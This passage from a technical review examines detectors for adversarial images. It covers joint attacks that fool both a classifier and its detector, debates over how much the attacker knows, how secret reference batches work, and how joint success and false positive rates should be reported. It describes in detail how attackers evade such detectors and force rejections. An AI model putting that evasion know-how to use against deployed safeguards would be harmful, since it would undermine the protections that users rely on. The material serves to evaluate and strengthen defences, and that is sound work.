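*Learning to Verify* reports more modest results from a similar approach. The detector, called a verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier. The defender freezes the original and trains the copy to give attacked images their true labels. The system then flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the label the classifier chose.

For an image with true label y and target label r, the training attack minimises

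L( f(x′), r ) − L( g(x′), y ) + 0.05 · G(x′, r)

Here f is the classifier, g the verifier and L the cross-entropy loss. G is low if the classifier's hidden layers respond to the image much as they do to clean images of class r. The attack takes seven PGD steps with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

The middle term rewards the attack when the verifier no longer recognises the true class, even if the system still detects the attack. For example, if the classifier outputs "airplane" and the verifier outputs "ship", the system flags the image. Some of the training may therefore use images that pose no threat.

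Each test used 1,000 successful targeted attacks optimised against both models. The table shows the share of these attacks that the verifier accepted, at false positive rates between 5.1% and 5.6%. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
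| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, L∞ 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack refined with PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner style, L2 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

At least 96% of attempts produced the target label, so the joint success rates are only slightly lower than these figures. Each attempt had a single assigned target, so an attacker who tried all nine wrong labels, as in the 2020 re-tests, would do at least as well and probably better.

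Most of the remaining protection comes from joint training. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 53.8% of PGD attacks with joint training and 99.8% without it. The term G made the verifier more accurate on clean images but slightly easier to evade. Removing G lowered the 57.2% in the table to 51.1%.

The verifier did about as well against APGD and AutoAttack, which were not used in its training, as against PGD. But both attacks follow gradients under the same L∞ budget, and the AutoAttack images went through a final round of PGD. The L2 attack was less similar to the attacks used in training, and it succeeded against the verifier almost every time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

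The size of the change may matter as much as the type of attack. The largest change in training was 8/255 to every number in an image. On CIFAR-10, that gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, so the L2 budget of 3.0 allowed much larger changes than any in training. On STL-10, whose images are 96×96 pixels, it gives about 5.2, so 3.0 would be well within the range used in training. This could explain why the verifier did so much better on STL-10. A test on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget below 1.74 would help to separate the effect of size from that of attack type.

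### A detector that never saw a joint attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also wrote *Learning to Verify*, but they trained the *GraphRectify* detector only on ten-step PGD attacks against the classifier. GraphRectify reads four of the classifier's hidden stages and learns how they relate to each other. Its main purpose is to let a defender who replaces the classifier keep most of the old detector.

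Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify with four joint attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255 that weighted the classifier and the detector equally in the loss. Averaged over all tests, the attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, and the detector had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a similar detector trained from scratch for the new classifier. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify was right 70.8% of the time. They report neither a false positive rate nor a joint success rate. If half of the test images were clean, the false positive rate and the share of attacks it missed add up to about 58%.

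The verifier in *Learning to Verify* had an AUC of only 0.79 against joint PGD on CIFAR-10, despite its training on joint attacks. Taken at face value, this would suggest that such training is unnecessary. But the GraphRectify attacks behaved strangely:

| Joint attack | Steps | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 |
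| APGD style | 100 | 0.912 |

The attack became easier to detect the longer it ran, even though half of its loss was for evading the detector. The cross-entropy term has no cut-off, so the longer attacks may have had the same problem as the combined attack on deep Bayes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not try other weights, and they list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

### The cost in clean images

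Lapid and colleagues argue that their approach does not trade clean accuracy for robustness, because the classifier does not change. But they report success rates for a system that rejects 5% of clean images, which then get no label.

On CIFAR-10, this loss of accuracy on clean images is about the same as the loss from adversarially training the classifier. Mądry's adversarially trained classifier labels 87.4% of clean images correctly. The ordinary classifier in *Learning to Verify* labels 93.0% correctly, but the system rejects 5.6% of clean images. The system therefore returns the right label for at least 87.4% of clean images, and for more if the classifier would have mislabelled some of the rejected ones.

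The protection is similar too. In the test by Yin and colleagues, Mądry's classifier mislabelled 53.1% of images attacked at 8/255. It gets 12.7% wrong without an attack, so the attack succeeded on about 46% of the images the classifier had labelled correctly. The verifier did slightly worse, accepting 57% of successful attacks. The comparison favours the verifier, because each attack on it had to produce one particular label, while any mistake by Mądry's classifier counted.

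The verifier labels only 85.7% of clean images correctly. Training on attacks made it less accurate, as it does with an ordinary classifier, but its mistakes lead to rejected images or missed attacks instead of wrong labels. This can be an advantage because rejected images can be passed to a person, as Metzen and colleagues suggest, while a wrong label may go unnoticed.

A defender can also change the threshold without retraining. In *Learning to Verify*, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 5% would reduce the share of PGD attacks caught on CIFAR-10 from 38.8% to 21.5%.

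Training on joint attacks is also computationally demanding. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes because it takes much more computation than ordinary adversarial training. Yin and colleagues, who need a detector for every class, call the computation required a major drawback of their method.

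## Whether perfect knowledge is the right test, and what to report

In most of the tests above, the attacker knows both the classifier and the detector. Researchers disagree about whether a defence should have to withstand such an attacker. Even those who accept the test often report its results in a way that hides the attacker's success rate.

### Should the attacker know the detector?

Carlini and Wagner hold that a detector's designers have to show both that it catches attacks by someone unaware of it and that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. To test the second, the designers should run a strong iterative attack on a combined loss.

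This test can also make other tests unnecessary, because an attacker who knows more can do everything a less informed one can. If the best perfect-knowledge attack fails, less informed attackers will fail too, and if a zero-knowledge attack succeeds, better informed attackers can use the same attack. A limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

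Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that this standard is too demanding. (Miller and Kesidis had also helped design the detector in *When Not to Classify*.) They prefer to test against an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. An attacker can often learn the classifier by training a similar one or by querying the real one and copying its answers. Detectors have no standard design for an attacker to guess, and there may be no way to query them. Only an insider would therefore know the detector down to its threshold, and the three researchers think defenders should stop insiders by other means, such as restricting who knows what.

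They also consider the contest unfair, since the attacker knows everything and the defender has to build the detector without knowing the attack. Withstanding such an attacker may be impossible even in theory. They point out that a defender can prevent perfect knowledge by keeping several detectors and picking one at random for each image. An attacker could look for images that pass all of them, much as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout, but this might require larger changes to the images.

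Miller and colleagues also object that Carlini and Wagner's requirement does not mention false positives, but Carlini and Wagner request detection rates at 1% false positives in the same list of recommendations.

Keeping their own detector secret lowered the attacker's peak joint success from the 25% given earlier to about 13%. The real difference may be larger, because the attacker who knew about the detector used the crude one-pixel-at-a-time search.

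Miller and colleagues also count the computation an attack requires in the defence's favour. On their hardware, creating a Carlini-Wagner adversarial example for CIFAR-10 took 0.72 seconds on average, and checking an image took 0.00114 seconds. They put the ratio at about 700, though the two times give about 630. Evading the detector as well would require still more computation from the attacker.

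This is weak protection. An attacker who needs 0.72 seconds per adversarial example could make 5,000 in an hour. The defender also has to check every image, so if one in 10,000 is an attack, the defender spends 11.4 seconds on checks for every 0.72 seconds the attacker spends. A slow detector like the one by Yu and colleagues makes the ratio worse for the defender.

### How much secrecy buys

Carlini and Wagner reported experiments in 2017 on attacks that transfer from a copy of a detector to the original, although Miller and colleagues write that nobody has shown that such attacks transfer well. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, attackers with limited knowledge built their own version of each detector from separate data. The last column shows how much larger the changes had to be when the attack was designed to transfer.

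| Defence | What the attacker used | Success against the defender's version | Extra L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | A density estimate from a separate 5% of the training data | As with perfect knowledge | None |
| Dropout | A network trained on different data | 90% | None |
| Dropout | The same, with a stronger attack | 98% | 15% |
| Metzen's hidden-layer detector | The real classifier, and a detector trained on the other half of the data | 84% | None |
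| Metzen's hidden-layer detector | The same, with a higher-confidence attack | 98% | 28% |

The defender used the other 95% of the data for the density detector, and keeping that data secret made no difference. The dropout attack transferred well because even the perfect-knowledge version had to work on networks the attacker had never seen.

These experiments show that hiding a detector's parameters and training data gives little protection. They do not test attackers who don't know what kind of detector is in use, which is the case Miller and colleagues have in mind and one where secrecy can help more. One simple defence in the 2017 study blurs each image before classifying it. This corrected the labels of 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples from attackers who ignored the blur. To fool the classifier anyway, these attackers needed changes three times as large. An attacker who knew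 about the blur could treat it as an extra layer of the network and needed no larger changes than without the blur.

But a weak detector can fail against an attacker who does not know its design. Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten defences they tested were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence. The original tests had often used weaker attacks.

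Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, give more evidence that secrecy helps the defense. They train a classifier to be uncertain about images unlike its training data, and use that uncertainty as the detection score. They report that evasive attacks were hard to construct even with full knowledge, and failed entirely in the black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the network.

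### A detector with a hidden reference batch

In a more recent test, the attacker lacks only one piece of information. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) protects models that process images and text together, such as CLIP. These models turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the detector compares with a random batch of clean embeddings. One version of the detector, k-NN, averages the distances to the ten nearest embeddings in the batch and flags the image if the average is too high.

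Another version uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how the distances to the nearest embeddings are spread out:

LID = −1 / ( average of log( rⱼ / r_max ) )

Here rⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest embedding and r_max is the largest of these distances. With three neighbours at distances 2, 5 and 10, LID is about 1.3. At distances 8, 9 and 10, it is about 9.1, because even the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the furthest. Adversarial examples tend to have higher LID values. The detector computes LID at several layers and combines the results with a logistic regression.

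The attacker knows the model, the type of detector, the scoring method and how the defender sets the threshold, but computes the score from a different clean batch. The attack adds the score to its loss with a fixed weight of 0.1. The table shows the AUC for image-only attacks on the task of matching photographs from the Flickr30k dataset to captions.

| Model | k-NN, attack ignores detector | k-NN, attack includes detector | LID, attack ignores detector | LID, attack includes detector |
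|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call GeoDetect robust to these attacks, but the k-NN results do not support this. k-NN's AUC of 0.51 is close to guessing, even though the attacker never had the defender's batch. LID did better on three of the models. On the fourth, its AUC of 0.32 means it usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

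The higher LID scores may partly reflect a weak attack. On both CLIP models, the defender computed LID from 100 neighbours, but the attack used only 20. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined image and text embedding, including the detector in the loss made the attack easier to detect, raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.90. Searching over the weight would help show whether a better attack exists.

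These results do not show how much knowing the hidden batch would help an attacker, because measuring that requires running the same attack with the defender's actual batch. Knowing it might not help much. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues note that the nearest neighbours in a single batch can give misleading gradients, and that using a different batch avoids this.

Researchers who publish a detector and its code, as Hasanebrahimi and colleagues did, can't assume that attackers won't know how it works. A defender who expects secrecy to help should report both a zero-knowledge test, which shows how the detector does while its design is secret, and a perfect-knowledge test, which shows how it does if attackers learn the design. The difference between the two results shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

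### Reporting joint success

Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. It might catch 20% of attacks and flag no clean images, or catch every attack and flag 80% of clean images. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so Carlini and Wagner ask for the detection rate and the false positive rate separately.

Those two rates leave out how often the attack fools the classifier, so evaluations of a paired defence should include joint success. Malinin and Gales proposed this measure under the same name in 2018.

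However, they quote it at the equal error rate, the threshold at which joint success equals the share of clean images rejected (the false positive rate). This threshold changes with the attack. If one attack gives an equal error rate of 5% and another gives 20%, the second figure applies when the system also rejects 20% of clean images. If the system rejected only 5% of them, the second attack would succeed at least 20% of the time, and probably more often. Reporting joint success at a fixed false positive rate makes the two attacks comparable.

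The attacker chooses λ, so a report should also give joint success for a range of values, including zero. A single value can be badly wrong, as the *TriScore* results showed. The highest joint success in the range is the success rate of an attacker who must use the same λ for every image.

As noted for deep Bayes, an attacker with perfect knowledge can do better by trying every setting on each image and submitting only a result that both fools the classifier and evades the detector. The relevant number is the share of images for which at least one setting succeeds.

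Against GBZ with logit detection, the four joint success rates were about 6%, 17%, 22% and 8%. The share depends on how much these successes overlap:

| How the successes overlap | Images beaten by at least one setting |
|---|---|
| λ = 1 beats every image that any other setting beats | 22% |
| The settings succeed independently of each other | 44% |
| No image is beaten by two settings | 53% |

Researchers can find the exact number without running any more attacks, by recording whether each setting succeeded on each image.

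This number is less relevant to an attacker who can't check the detector in advance. They would have to submit the different versions and hope that one works, and the detector might flag the others. For them, the result from the best single setting is a better estimate.

### An example of a published sweep

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, tested their detector at seven weights. SpaNN is designed to detect adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker can print and place on an object, unlike the small changes considered elsewhere in this debate. The patches in the test were meant to stop a vision system from detecting people.

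A patch tends to produce a dense cluster of strong responses in a network's first layer. Earlier detectors often counted a response as strong if it exceeded one fixed threshold, which an attacker could learn to stay below. SpaNN uses 20 thresholds by default. At each one, it groups neighbouring strong responses and measures features such as the number of groups. A small network then classifies the input as attacked or clean based on how these features change across the thresholds.

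The attack minimises

(1 − γ) · L + γ · L_SpaNN

where L is low if the patch hides people and L_SpaNN is the detection score. The weight γ took the values 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95, which correspond to values of λ from 0 to 19. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained five patches at each weight and showed how much the results varied. This is a wider sweep than most of those described earlier, and the repeated runs help to separate the effect of γ from chance.

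As γ rose, the patches became both harder to detect and less effective. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that SpaNN is robust, because effectiveness fell faster than detection. But joint success can still rise when this happens. Suppose effectiveness falls from 80% to 50% and detection from 95% to 75%. If the detector catches effective and ineffective patches equally often, joint success triples from 4% to 12.5%. (These numbers are made up.)

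The published curves do not show whether this happened, because they plot effectiveness and detection separately and the detection rate includes patches that failed to hide anyone. Counting the images in which a patch hid someone without being detected would have given the joint success rate at each weight. The curves also leave out the false positive rate because the attack does not affect it, but readers need that rate to interpret the detection rate.

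The attack may also have been weak. SpaNN's thresholds and groupings have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues do not explain how the attack gets around this.

They also ran the same patches against four other detectors that the attack had not targeted. Detection rates fell for all four, though for one of them only at the highest weights. An attacker may therefore not need to know which detector a system uses. But three of these detectors check whether covering a suspicious area changes the system's output, so they can miss a patch because it has no effect, and part of the fall may come from patches that no longer worked.

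### Why the false positive rate matters so much

The studies described here chose very different false positive rates. Li and colleagues used 5%, Miller, Wang and Kesidis used 14% in their joint attack, and Yu and colleagues used 20% for their main results. Even Carlini and Wagner's 1% may be too high where attacks are rare.

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. For every 10,000 inputs, it catches 0.9 attacks on average. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 clean inputs.

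| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 14% | 1,400 | 0.06% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.04% |

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half of the flagged inputs to be attacks. The table also overstates how well the detector does at the lower rates, because a stricter threshold would catch fewer than 90% of attacks.

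Experiments can hide this problem because they often use equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On such a mixture, about 95% of the images that the same detector flags at a 5% false positive rate would be attacks. Under a heavy attack, with one input in ten malicious, that share would fall to two thirds. A suitable false positive rate therefore depends on how common attacks are, which defenders may not know.

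Combining detectors can increase false alarms. One defence in the 2017 study accepts an image only if every stage in a series of tests accepts it. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of Carlini-Wagner attacks but also rejected 37% of clean images. The full series rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

### What happens to flagged inputs

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Miller and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could pull over and wait for instructions, and that a hospital could scan a patient again. They accept that detection may be impractical if it produces too many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 5%, a car that pulled over whenever the detector flagged an image would stop for about one in every 20 clean images.

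Whether rejecting an attacked image does harm also depends on who made it. If the attacker created the image and submitted it, no honest user needs the correct label, so rejecting it harms no one. But if the attacker intercepted someone else's image and altered it, that person still needs the correct label. Miller and colleagues use this distinction to argue that detecting an attack is often more useful than labelling the image correctly.

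Rejection can also cause harm. An attacker who intercepts valid images may want only to have them rejected, so that a patient gets no diagnosis or a car keeps stopping. This attacker does not have to fool the classifier, so there is no trade-off between fooling it and evading the detector. They can run PGD on the detection score alone, raising it until the detector flags the image. Against a density detector, for example, this means moving the image's features away from those of the training images.

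Such an attack may need to change the image very little, since CCAT rejected digits that had been only slightly altered. Scanning the patient again helps only if the attacker can't alter the second scan too. A higher threshold would make it harder to force a rejection, but would also let more misclassified images through.

Joint success does not measure this risk, because it counts every rejection as a failure for the attacker. Where rejections cause harm, evaluations should also report the share of correctly labelled, accepted images that an attacker can get flagged within the budget.

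Attackers can also learn about the detector from the system's rejections. Miller and colleagues warn that if attackers can see the system's answers, it should not return "don't know" for flagged images, because that would let attackers query the detector. But rejections are difficult to hide if an honest user needs to know that the image went unlabelled, or if the system responds visibly, for example by pulling a car over. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore has to assess how much an attacker could learn from rejections.
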